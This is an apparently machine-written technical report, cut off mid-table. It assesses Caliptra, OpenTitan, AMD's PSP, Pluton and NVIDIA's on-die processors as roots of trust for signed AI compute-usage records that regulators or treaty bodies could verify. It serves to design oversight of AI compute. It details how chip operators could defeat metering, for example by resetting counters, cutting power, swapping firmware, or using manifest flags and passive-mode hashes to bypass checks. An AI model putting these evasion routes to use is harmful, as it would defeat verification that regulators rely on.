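# Silicon Roots of Trust as Compute Meters: Caliptra, OpenTitan, AMD PSP and Pluton

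## What a root of trust is and what a compute meter needs from it

A root of trust is a small security processor, with its own memory and secret keys, that checks the code a larger chip runs at startup. Everything else on the chip relies on it working correctly, hence the name. Some vendors build it into the same die as the main processor (an integrated design), and others put it on the board as a separate chip (a discrete design). It is usually there to keep tampered software off phones, laptops and servers.

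Compute metering would be a new use for roots of trust. Developers train and run AI models on accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips), and the amount of computation is one of the few inputs to AI development that an outsider could hope to measure. In theory, a root of trust could sign an accelerator's activity counts and send them to a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, which would then not have to take the chip owner's word. Four existing designs are candidates: the open-source Caliptra and OpenTitan, AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), and Microsoft's Pluton.

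### One usage record

Such a meter produces usage records, each a signed statement that a given chip did a given amount of work in a given interval. A hypothetical record might list chip 48213, 14:00 to 15:00 on 3 March, $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ floating-point operations, and record number 2,207, followed by a signature. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The count in this record equals $10^{15}$ operations a second for the full hour. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A training run would need about 2.8 million records like this one to reach that threshold, equivalent to ten thousand chips running for eleven and a half days. The verifier, the outside party that checks the records, therefore has to add up millions of them, and a missing record distorts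 the total as much as a false one.

Regulators are the obvious customers for a compute meter. Besides the EU, the United States required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until an executive order revoked the rule in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. Governments that control chip exports might also want usage records. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the proposed US Chip Security Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how buyers use chips after export. A treaty limiting AI training would be the hardest case, because each state would be metering a rival with the means and the motive to cheat.

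Cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates those logs as usable for oversight today. But those logs describe what customers did. Ordinary logging software is not enough when the operator, meaning whoever possesses and runs the chips, has to report on its own activity. The operator has administrator rights on the host machine, the server that the accelerator plugs into, and can edit the log or patch the driver so that it halves every reading. The chip's own performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as clock cycles, instructions or bytes moved) are also open to tampering. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that users can control and reset these counters directly, since chip makers included them for debugging and performance tuning. The operator can also interfere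 with the hardware, for example by rewriting the memory chip that holds the firmware or cutting the power just before the chip saves a count.

Chip security has mostly protected the user's secrets from others, but in metering, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the user may be the attacker.

### How a chip proves what it booted

Firmware is the low-level code that a device loads when it powers up, and metering firmware collects counts and builds usage records. Before reading any numbers, a verifier needs to know whether the chip is running the metering firmware that everyone agreed on. Hash functions and digital signatures help with this check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 function, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs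 a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message.

Suppose a chip boots two pieces of firmware, a loader $F_1$ and then the metering firmware $F_2$. The root of trust runs first, from code that the factory fixed in the silicon. It checks that the vendor, the company that designed the chip, signed $F_1$, and it will not start $F_1$ otherwise. This is secure boot. It also hashes $F_1$ before running it and stores the hash where later code cannot alter it, which is measured boot. The storage is a Platform Configuration Register, or PCR. Software cannot write an arbitrary value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means hashing new data together with the old value:

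$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(F))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The chip repeats both steps for $F_2$. Because the register started at zero, it now holds $H(H(0 \,\|\, H(F_1)) \,\|\, H(F_2))$. If the operator swaps in $F_2'$, a version that halves every count, the register holds a different value, and no later extension can restore the expected value unless someone breaks the hash function.

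In remote attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The root of trust signs this number together with the register value and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent (otherwise the operator could replay an old answer), and compares the register value with one it has computed from the approved firmware files. A standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) serves a similar purpose by deriving the chip's keys from a built-in secret and the hash of the firmware, so altered firmware ends up with different keys.

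Secure boot and measured boot catch different things. An old version of the metering firmware with a known bug still carries a valid vendor signature, so secure boot would let it start unless the chip also blocks old versions. Measured boot wouldn't stop it either, but the verifier would see the wrong hash.

Attestation establishes only which code started on the chip. A person has to read and test that code to find out whether it counts correctly, and even correct code can receive false numbers. Nothing underneath the root of trust checks it, so a flaw or back door introduced at the factory would undermine every signature the chip makes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to verify that a factory built a chip as designed and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

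### Five tasks for a compute meter

A meter built on a root of trust must do five things, and these are the criteria for assessing Caliptra, OpenTitan, the PSP and Pluton.

1. Prove which metering firmware runs. This is the example above. Without it, the operator can load firmware that under-reports and still produce records with perfectly valid signatures. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making the mechanism open-source, which would help the operator as well, since the operator could then confirm that the firmware doesn't leak anything beyond the agreed counts.

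2. Hold a signing key that the operator cannot copy. Anyone who extracts the key can write usage records on a laptop, and the verifier has no way to tell these from real ones. O'Gara and colleagues want the chip to generate the key pair itself, because a factory that generates keys elsewhere and copies them in could also keep a copy. The public half then goes into a registry so that the verifier can match each record to a known chip. They also favour keeping the key in a small separate module, where flaws in the main processor are less likely to expose it.

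3. Obtain true counts. A root of trust will sign whatever reaches it. O'Gara and colleagues say this about cryptographic modules in general: if something has corrupted the input, correct processing does not make the output trustworthy. Their remedy is a "secure meter", a counter that the user cannot reset and that covers quantities such as arithmetic operations and the volume of data moving on and off the chip. In ordinary use a root of trust has no reason to read an accelerator's activity counters at all, so this is probably the task for which existing designs offer the least ready-made help.

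4. Keep records ordered and complete. Each record needs a sequence number or running total that only goes up and that survives a loss of power, so that the verifier notices a gap. An operator can choose the moment when the power fails, which makes this harder than it sounds. There is also a kind of incompleteness that no chip can detect by itself, namely a chip whose records never arrive because the operator never declared it. For that the verifier needs a list of which chips exist and who owns them.

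5. Stay isolated from the accelerator and the operator. The accelerator runs the operator's code, so a weakness in the mailbox, the shared buffer through which the rest of the chip sends commands to the root of trust, could expose the key or the stored totals. Physical attacks belong here as well.

How much isolation is needed depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work that ranges from attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, to those who spend a lot but still want to hide the attack, to those who spend a lot and do not care who finds out. Ansari argues that cheating only has to cost companies more than complying, and that a state's attack only has to leave evidence an inspector can find later, so perfect tamper-proofing is the wrong target. This standard is easier to meet, but it only works if someone inspects the chips.

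### The proposal since 2024

The Washington think tank CNAS set out much of the current idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). It proposed that a chip's user could make checkable claims about, for example, how much computation a training run used. The claims would come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. A hardened security module on every high-end data-centre AI chip would ensure that the firmware was valid and up to date. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features, but that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

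According to Ansari, RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms noted that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and data-link traffic, and that extra logic could limit these quantities under a licence. The report also described a scheme that would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance once its licence expired. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a minimal licensing design that could be delivered as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to chips with fairly common security features. That December, CNAS (2024) recommended public funding for research on such mechanisms and export-rule concessions for companies that install them.

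Most of this work is about licences, which can stop a chip from running, and relatively little of it is about records. Both need the same meter, because a licence for a fixed amount of work is enforceable only if the chip counts that work accurately. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop, discuss records more explicitly. They describe "compute accounting" through signed measurements as part of verifiable training and inference, one of the four mechanisms they cover. They leave open which metrics to use and how to stop an operator from manipulating them.

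Later proposals moved away from existing security hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a guarantee processor, an extra processor on the device that would produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) calls firmware mechanisms a near-term solution but warns that sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. A root of trust that signs every usage record is a single point of failure, so the warning applies to all four designs.

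### How ready the pieces are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist, "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering and not fundamental research, "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means a concept with no clear way to build it. The entries that bear on metering are these:

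| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype; 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years for wide deployment |
| Remote attestation on commercial hardware | Near-term | The H100 already ships with factory-fused keys, secure boot and attestation |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D | Existing protections target cloud customers, not an owner who attacks the chip |
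| Attestation of whole workloads inside a TEE | Requires R&D | GPU versions did not yet support work that spans several GPUs |

The estimate of 18 months to 4 years in the first row comes from the January 2024 CNAS report, where it mainly covered hardening chips against tampering and was not specific to building a meter. The last row also relies on an older source, which noted that NVIDIA had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature, taking the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed. No panel of engineers reviewed them. Unpublished work inside chip companies could be further along.

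Ansari also compares ways to build the meter. Reusing the existing performance counters is the cheapest option, according to Ansari, but also the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware interfaces can access those counters. Ansari would accept them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers and reserve a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure for international verification.

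As of April 2026, no AI accelerator was known to produce signed usage records for a regulator. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter, and nobody had fabricated either the guarantee-processor design or the embedded off-switch. The H100 probably comes closest because its root of trust can attest to its firmware and it has counters for the relevant activity, but according to Ansari, those counters still have to be adapted for oversight.

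## Which chips carry Caliptra, OpenTitan, AMD PSP and Pluton

A root of trust can easily meter an accelerator only if it is already inside one, and most of the four designs are in other kinds of chips. Pluton is in PC processors, and OpenTitan has reached Chromebooks. Caliptra's founders had GPUs in mind from the start, but as of October 2026 no vendor appears to have publicly confirmed using it in an AI accelerator. AMD puts the PSP in its Instinct accelerators. NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI accelerators, uses security processors of its own design.

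Vendors are often vague about which root-of-trust design a chip contains. A company can belong to a project, send engineers to its conferences and advertise a "silicon root of trust" without naming the design it uses. Firm evidence is a vendor document or driver code that ties a named design to a named chip, and very little of it exists for accelerators.

### Caliptra's purpose and hardware

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 within the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open-source chip designs, now hosts the code. Cloud companies use chips from many vendors, which makes it hard to get consistent security reports from their hardware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, aims for a common core of functions that the chips in every device on a cloud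 platform would implement. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide deck for chip designers, lists CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives as targets.

The founders deliberately kept the scope small. Caliptra gives a chip an identity, stores hashes of whatever the chip boots, and signs reports of those hashes. The founders left firmware updates and recovery from corrupted firmware to parts of the system outside the Core, reasoning that an attacker with physical access can block those functions wherever they sit. CHIPS Alliance also limits the services to the "control plane", which covers jobs such as powering up a system or starting a task, and does not require Caliptra to encrypt data at full network speed. Signing an hourly usage record would fit within that limit, but CHIPS Alliance does not specify metering as a function and leaves advanced applications to later work.

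Caliptra Core, the fixed security block, has its own processor and memory. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the processor is VeeR EL2, a simple 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. It has 256 KiB of memory for code and another 256 KiB for data. Separate hardware engines handle elliptic-curve signatures, AES encryption and several hash functions. Recent versions add ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange, both of which should withstand attacks by a quantum computer. A key vault stores secret keys, which firmware can use but not read.

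Some of the published memory sizes disagree. The mailbox is 256 KiB in the hardware specification but 128 KiB in the main specification, and the hardware specification lists 96 KiB of read-only memory but an address range for it of only 48 KiB. The mailbox discrepancy hardly matters for metering, because either size would hold a usage record many times over. It matters more that the Core keeps nothing in its own memory through a full power cycle, so anything permanent has to go into fuses (tiny one-time switches that the surrounding chip provides) or into storage outside the Core.

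CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than 1 square millimetre of a large chip. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer on the project who put it at well under 1 square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class manufacturing process. The largest die that current lithography machines can print is roughly 850 square millimetres, so Caliptra would use about 0.1% of a full-size accelerator die. The engineer was describing a minimal design without update or recovery functions, and the fuller version with a second processor is presumably bigger. Even so, its area is unlikely to stop a vendor from including it.

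### What "adopted unmodified" means

CHIPS Alliance intends chip designers to use the reference hardware description and firmware exactly as published. Memory blocks differ between manufacturing processes, however, so the Core leaves its memories outside the fixed design for designers to supply. Designers also provide the fuses and the physical noise source for random numbers, and may connect a random number generator that the chip already has.

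Anyone may read, use or contribute to Caliptra's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the four founding companies control the standard version. According to CHIPS Alliance, a technical committee drawn from those companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. The four companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all design AI accelerators (Instinct, TPU, Maia and NVIDIA's GPUs, respectively). If each has one vote, any two of them could keep a metering function out of the standard firmware.

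A vendor acting alone therefore can't add metering code to the Core and still follow the adopt-as-is rule. It would have to run the code on another processor and use the Core only for signatures. Since version 2.0, Caliptra has come with an optional second processor that would suit this job.

### Passive mode and subsystem mode

In passive mode, which was the only mode in version 1, Caliptra records and reports what another processor boots. For example, in an accelerator that has the vendor's own boot processor, that processor and Caliptra start together at power-on. The vendor's boot code waits until Caliptra signals that it is ready, then sends Caliptra its firmware through the mailbox. Caliptra checks the signature, hashes the firmware and starts it. The accelerator's own firmware then loads in stages. Before starting the next stage, each stage hashes it and stores the hash in Caliptra.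 Once the chip is up, Caliptra can sign a report of all the stored hashes.

In this mode, Caliptra can reject only its own firmware. For all other firmware, it relies on the vendor's boot code to send the correct hash. The vendor can start some of the accelerator's firmware before Caliptra's, and Caliptra's read-only boot code then holds up to eight of these early hashes. A chip that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next full restart.

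Subsystem mode adds the MCU (Manufacturer Control Unit), which runs firmware specific to the chip, and gives Caliptra the authority to approve what boots. A management controller on the server board streams the firmware in piece by piece:

1. Caliptra's own firmware arrives first, and Caliptra's read-only code checks and starts it.
2. A signed list of approved firmware for the rest of the chip follows. Caliptra verifies the list and keeps the relevant entries.
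3. The MCU's firmware comes next. Caliptra writes it into the MCU's memory, compares its hash with the list, and only then lets the MCU run it.
4. The MCU fetches all the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

The MCU is probably the best place to run metering firmware. CHIPS Alliance supplies a development kit for it, with a reference boot program, emulators for testing, and Tock, a small operating system that keeps applications separate from its kernel. A vendor could write the meter as a Tock application. In passive mode there is no MCU, so the meter would have to run on whatever processor the vendor already has.

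The Caliptra mode a chip can use depends on when its designers froze the design. On CHIPS Alliance's roadmap, version 1.0 dates from February 2024, 1.1 from September 2024 and 2.0 from April 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 hardware release in October 2025. Large chips usually take two years or more to go from design to volume production, so an accelerator with Caliptra that shipped in 2026 would more likely have passive mode than the full subsystem.

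### OpenTitan: Earl Grey and Darjeeling

Google announced OpenTitan in 2019 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge that maintains the code. Google had already built a proprietary security chip called Titan for its servers, and OpenTitan was meant to offer similar protection in a design that anyone could inspect. Like Caliptra, it uses the Apache 2.0 licence, but the project is broader and produces complete chips as well as reusable parts.

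Earl Grey, the discrete version of OpenTitan, has a 32-bit RISC-V core called Ibex, 128 KiB of working memory and 1 MiB of flash storage. It has engines for AES and the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, and a separate coprocessor does the large-number arithmetic for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton produces the chip, and Google uses it in Chromebooks.

Built-in flash would suit a meter, which has to keep its running total when the power goes off. But Earl Grey is a separate chip, so it could receive an accelerator's counts only over the circuit board's wiring, where the operator can reach the signals. CHIPS Alliance says that with discrete roots of trust in general, a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass the checks by inserting a device on the wires between a chip and its flash memory.

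Darjeeling is the integrated version, for server chips. It keeps the Ibex core and most of the engines but has no flash, because flash is hard to build on the advanced processes that server chips use. It adds mailboxes so that other processors on the same chip can send it requests. It is the OpenTitan design that could go inside an accelerator, where it would do much the same job as Caliptra in subsystem mode. No accelerator vendor is known to have announced a chip that contains Darjeeling.

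In the public part of the 2026 roadmap, the discrete OpenTitan chip is planned to go next into Google's own data centres. A second-generation chip would add lattice-based signatures, the family that includes ML-DSA. Neither step would put OpenTitan inside an AI accelerator, but a discrete chip in the same server could still sign records collected by another component.

The two open projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, partly overlap. Caliptra's optional random number generator reuses OpenTitan's entropy-source and random-number blocks with a different bus interface. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) preview of that October's OCP summit lists a talk by Google and lowRISC on testing Caliptra 2.2, the next version. If a regulator paid for an independent review of one design, part of that work would apply to the other.

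### AMD's PSP

Of the four, the PSP has been in ordinary servers the longest. AMD began adding it to processors around 2013 and has included it in every CPU of the Zen family, from laptop chips to the EPYC server line. It is an Arm core on the same die as the main processor, and it starts before the main cores. Researchers who reverse-engineered the firmware of early Zen chips found that the PSP has about 256 KiB of private memory. A cryptographic coprocessor next to the PSP handles AES, hashing, RSA, elliptic curves and random numbers. On EPYC chips the PSP also manages the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines.

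AMD renamed the PSP the AMD Secure Processor (ASP), and both names remain in use. In a security bulletin, AMD also refers to the ASP in its embedded processors (AMD, 2025).

Most of the PSP's firmware is closed. In 2023 AMD published the source code of one component, the firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines, so that customers could review it. AMD holds the signing keys, so an outsider who wrote a metering application would need AMD to sign it. The PSP is the least open of the designs that AMD could use, which makes it harder for a verifier to know exactly what produces the records.

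The PSP stands out because it is built into AMD's Instinct accelerators. AMD's open-source Linux driver contains code for a PSP block in Instinct chips such as the MI300 series, and uses that block to load and check the firmware of the GPU's other controllers. Driver code is better evidence than marketing, since the chip would not start properly if the code were wrong. An AMD accelerator therefore already contains a processor that has its own memory and keys and helps load the firmware.

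It is less clear which root of trust AMD's newest products carry. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that the sixth-generation EPYC server CPU gains post-quantum cryptography in its root of trust. AMD co-founded Caliptra, and Caliptra 2.x has that feature, but AMD could just as well have upgraded the PSP.

### Pluton

Microsoft developed Pluton from security hardware in the Xbox One and later used it in Azure Sphere, its platform for internet-connected devices. In November 2020, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm announced a version for Windows PCs. AMD shipped it first, in the Ryzen 6000 laptop processors of 2022. Qualcomm includes it in Snapdragon chips for Windows laptops, and Intel added it to the Core Ultra 200V series in 2024.

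Pluton sits on the same die as the PC's main processor and has its own processor, memory, random number generator and engines for hashing, encryption and signatures. Microsoft has published little about the size of that memory or the processor core in the PC versions. Pluton mainly acts as a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a standard component that stores keys and boot hashes and is a separate chip in many PCs. Because Pluton is inside the main processor, nobody can eavesdrop on the wires that would connect a separate TPM to it.

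Pluton's hardware design is closed, and Microsoft writes the firmware, which can reach PCs through Windows Update. Microsoft could therefore deliver the same metering code to chips from three vendors. That would make metering easier to deploy, but a treaty partner such as China might see Microsoft's control as a drawback.

No data-centre accelerator is publicly known to contain Pluton. Microsoft backs Caliptra for servers and helped design its feature for managing encryption keys in storage drives. Pluton is therefore the weakest candidate for metering large AI training runs, although it could matter for metering AI work on personal computers.

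### NVIDIA's on-die processors

NVIDIA is a Caliptra founder, but its current accelerators use a set of proprietary controllers. Three of them matter for metering:

| Processor | Job |
|---|---|
| FSP | Starts first on the H100 and later chips, and anchors the chain of firmware checks |
| SEC2 | Runs NVIDIA-signed security code and handles sensitive cryptographic work |
| GSP (GPU System Processor) | Runs much of the driver's work of starting and managing the GPU |

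The FSP most resembles a conventional root of trust. The GSP has less access to the chip's most sensitive secrets, but it can read activity more easily because it manages hardware that the driver would otherwise manage. A meter on an NVIDIA chip might collect counts on the GSP and have them signed with a key that the FSP protects.

NVIDIA open-sourced its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but the GSP firmware is still a signed binary, and the FSP's source code is not public either. An outside reviewer could read how the driver requests a measurement but not how the GPU produces one.

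### Looking for Caliptra in accelerators

SemiAnalysis headlined its article on Caliptra "First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips". Public sources do not yet confirm that all AI accelerators carry it.

AMD's Instinct MI455X is the best test case, because AMD is a founder of Caliptra and designed the chip after Caliptra 1.0 was available. AMD's white paper on the chip describes a "silicon root of trust" that supports SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to identify themselves and report what firmware they run. The paper names neither Caliptra nor the PSP. SPDM support does not show which root of trust the chip uses, because any root of trust can support SPDM, and in Caliptra's passive mode another processor can answer the SPDM messages while Caliptra only signs. AMD's product page for the MI400 series, which also covers the MI430X due in 2027, does not mention a root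 of trust.

The other founders, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft, all work on Caliptra, but none is known to have named an accelerator that carries it. CHIPS Alliance's summit preview lists "Caliptra workflows" among the subjects of a panel on managing AI racks, with speakers from NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle. In another session, engineers from Marvell and Altera present a scheme that would make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for all the hardware blocks on a chip. The companies evidently expect AI hardware to carry Caliptra, and some of that hardware may already do so without any announcement.

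Confirmed or advertised uses are in other kinds of chip. Axiado, which makes chips that manage and secure servers, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its product family. Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop the storage-key feature in version 2.1, which suggests that drive makers are interested but doesn't prove that any drive with Caliptra has shipped. A supplier's October 2026 release lists server-management, memory and networking chips, but no accelerators.

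AMD's Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs, 18 server CPUs and, judging by its tray layout, between 144 and 216 high-speed network cards. Every network card in such a rack could carry Caliptra while none of the GPUs did. The rack would then contain Caliptra, but this would be of little use to a meter that needs the GPUs' own counts. A network card could still attest to its own firmware and perhaps report how much data passed through it, which is a much cruder measure of computation than those counts.

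Anyone with a chip could check whether it carries Caliptra by requesting its certificate chain, without waiting for the vendor to announce it. CHIPS Alliance prescribes the name in the identity certificate that the vendor issues at the factory. In the 2.1 specification that name is still "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID". Finding it is good evidence that the chip contains Caliptra, since a vendor would have little reason to fake it. Not finding it would be weaker evidence that Caliptra is missing, because a vendor may not expose the full chain.

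### Several roots of trust on one chip

A chip can carry more than one of these designs. CHIPS Alliance expects a chip with Caliptra to also have a separate security engine that manages security for the rest of the chip. It describes the two as having different responsibilities, with neither ranking above the other. Caliptra's passive mode is meant for this arrangement. In subsystem mode, Caliptra takes over the other engine's role.

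In an AMD accelerator, the PSP could boot the chip as it does today, hash each piece of firmware (including the metering firmware) and send the hashes to Caliptra. The metering firmware would collect the counts and pass a finished record to Caliptra for signing. The verifier would then check one open, standard signing block instead of a different proprietary one for each vendor. AMD would keep its existing boot process, and NVIDIA could do the same with the FSP. However, the verifier would still have to trust the closed boot code that supplies the hashes.

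Commercial products already combine designs in this way. Axiado pairs Caliptra with a module called the Secure Vault. The Secure Vault handles secure boot, updates and recovery, while Caliptra stores the measurements and provides the chip's identity. AMD's Ryzen processors with Pluton also have a PSP. NVIDIA's H100 server boards have external root-of-trust chips for the GPUs in addition to the processors on the GPU die. An Earl Grey chip could play a similar role on a board whose accelerators contain Caliptra.

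Because the designs can coexist, it matters less which one each vendor has adopted today, but that doesn't add a block to chips already made. For the accelerators now in data centres, the realistic candidates are the PSP and NVIDIA's own processors, both of which are closed.

### Comparison

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan | AMD PSP | Pluton | NVIDIA's processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, 2022 | Google and lowRISC, 2019 | AMD, about 2013 | Microsoft; PC version announced 2020 | NVIDIA |
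| Processor core | VeeR EL2 (RISC-V), plus the MCU in subsystem mode | Ibex (RISC-V) | Arm | Little published for PCs | Several proprietary controllers |
| Private memory | 256 KiB for code, 256 KiB for data | Earl Grey: 128 KiB plus 1 MiB flash; Darjeeling: no flash | About 256 KiB in early Zen chips | Own memory, size not published | Varies by processor |
| Cryptographic engines | Elliptic curve, AES, hashing, ML-DSA, ML-KEM | AES, SHA-2, SHA-3, large-number coprocessor | AES, hashing, RSA, elliptic curve | Hashing, encryption, signatures | Proprietary, mainly around SEC2 and the FSP |
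| Position | Integrated | Earl Grey discrete, Darjeeling integrated | Integrated | Integrated | Integrated, with external chips on some boards |
| Openness | Open hardware and firmware; founders control the standard version | Open hardware and firmware | Closed, except one published firmware component | Closed | Closed firmware, open kernel driver |
| Known products | Server-management, memory and networking chips | Chromebooks (Earl Grey) | Ryzen, EPYC, embedded processors, Instinct | Windows PC processors from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs |
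| In an AI accelerator? | None publicly confirmed | None known | Yes, in Instinct chips such as the MI300 series; not named for the MI455X | None known | Yes |

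## Proving which metering firmware runs and who may change it

Caliptra has the most detailed public rules for proving which metering firmware runs, and in subsystem mode they work well as long as the chip keeps power. An operator who swaps the metering firmware and later swaps it back leaves a trace that it can remove only by cutting the power. Depending on a setting the vendor chooses, the operator may also be allowed to approve its own metering firmware.

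### From power-on to a running meter

A vendor could build an accelerator with Caliptra in subsystem mode and put the metering code in the firmware of the MCU, the second processor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lets chip makers add their own drivers, one of which could read the accelerator's counters.

At power-on, the Core and the MCU both start from read-only code (ROM). According to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the MCU's ROM passes the non-secret fuse values to the Core and sets up the interface that receives, in order, Caliptra's firmware, the signed manifest of approved firmware, and the MCU firmware.

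Caliptra's own firmware consists of a small loader, the First Mutable Code or FMC, and a larger runtime. The Core's ROM makes these checks before it runs either of them:

1. It hashes the list of vendor keys in the image and compares the result with a hash that the factory burned into the fuses. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the key in use.
2. It does the same for the owner's keys if the fuses contain a hash of them. If they don't, the ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the image.
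3. It verifies a vendor signature and an owner signature over a short header. Each party signs twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a key meant to withstand quantum computers.
4. It checks the hash of a table of contents against the header, and the hashes of the loader and the runtime against that table. The signatures on the header therefore cover every byte of code.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a minimum stored in fuses.

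Caliptra's runtime verifies and hashes the manifest. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* allows up to 127 entries, each with the SHA-384 hash of one firmware image. Caliptra first copies the MCU firmware into the MCU's memory, which the MCU cannot yet access, and only then hashes it. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the code between the check and the start. If the hash matches the manifest, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU jumps to the new code. If the operator edited the meter to halve every count, it would fail this check and never start.

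Two flags can weaken this check. Caliptra always requires the owner's signature on the list of approved images, but it requires the vendor's only if a flag in the manifest is set. If the flag is clear, an operator that is also the owner can put its own version of the meter on the list. The vendor's signature on the manifest's opening fields typically covers this flag, so the vendor controls it. A second flag, set per image, makes Caliptra skip the hash comparison for that image. A verifier therefore needs to check the manifest as well as the meter.

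The protection is also less certain for code outside the MCU. Caliptra can hash and authorise firmware for the accelerator's other controllers, but the vendor designs the circuits that hold each controller back until the go bit arrives, and CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations for them. A meter on one of those controllers would depend on circuits that the open specification doesn't cover.

### Passive mode

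In passive mode, Caliptra would not stop the altered meter, because it only records the hash that the vendor's boot code sends. The boot code may well refuse firmware without a valid signature, but that check is separate from Caliptra and has its own keys and rules. If the boot code lets the altered meter through, the verifier finds out only by requesting a report and seeing an unfamiliar hash.

The hash itself may also be false. CHIPS Alliance's threat table includes the case where the rest of the chip sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but leaves the countermeasure blank. An attacker who controls the boot code could start the altered meter and send Caliptra the approved hash. In subsystem mode, Caliptra itself hashes the MCU firmware, so faking that hash would require breaking Caliptra.

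### Keys that depend on the firmware

If a chip had one fixed signing key, altered firmware with access to the key could sign a report listing the approved hash. DICE prevents this by giving each layer of firmware a key that depends on that layer's own code.

Caliptra's chain starts from a random secret $U$, unique to the chip, which the fuses hold in scrambled form. Only Caliptra's hardware can unscramble it, and only during a cold boot, meaning a start after a complete loss of power. CHIPS Alliance derives each later secret from the one before it, using HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can compute the output without the key or work back from the output to the key. Leaving out some fixed text labels, the chain is:

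$$S_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(U,\ \text{label})$$
$$S_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(S_1,\ E)$$
$$S_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(S_2,\ \text{PCR0})$$
$$S_4 = \mathrm{HMAC}(S_3,\ H(\text{runtime}))$$

$E$ is extra randomness that the owner may burn into the fuses after taking delivery. PCR0 combines the hashes of the loader and of the vendor's and owner's keys with the chip's security state, including whether the debug port is locked and whether rollback protection is on. Caliptra derives a signing key pair from each secret.

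If the operator changes one bit of the loader, PCR0 changes, which changes $S_3$ and the key pair derived from it. The altered loader cannot recover the old key because the ROM has already overwritten $S_2$. The ROM also signs the certificate for the loader's key before the loader runs. The loader then signs the runtime's certificate and keeps $S_3$ from the runtime. A layer can therefore certify a false measurement of the code that runs after it, but it cannot falsify its own.

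When the debug port is unlocked, Caliptra erases its keys and replaces $U$ with a publicly known debug value, so a chip in that state cannot produce a report that passes as a production chip's.

The meter sits one layer above Caliptra's runtime, which issues keys to the rest of the chip through an interface called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE). The runtime derives these "leaf" keys from $S_4$ and the measurements of the chip's other firmware, which should include the MCU's. Replacing the metering firmware therefore changes the leaf key too.

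### What the verifier learns from the certificates

A verifier sends a random number and gets back a signature over it, along with this chain of certificates:

| Certificate | Signed with | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity (IDevID) | The vendor's factory key | The vendor made this chip, and this is its identity |
| Owner identity (LDevID) | The factory identity key | It is the same chip, with any randomness the owner has added |
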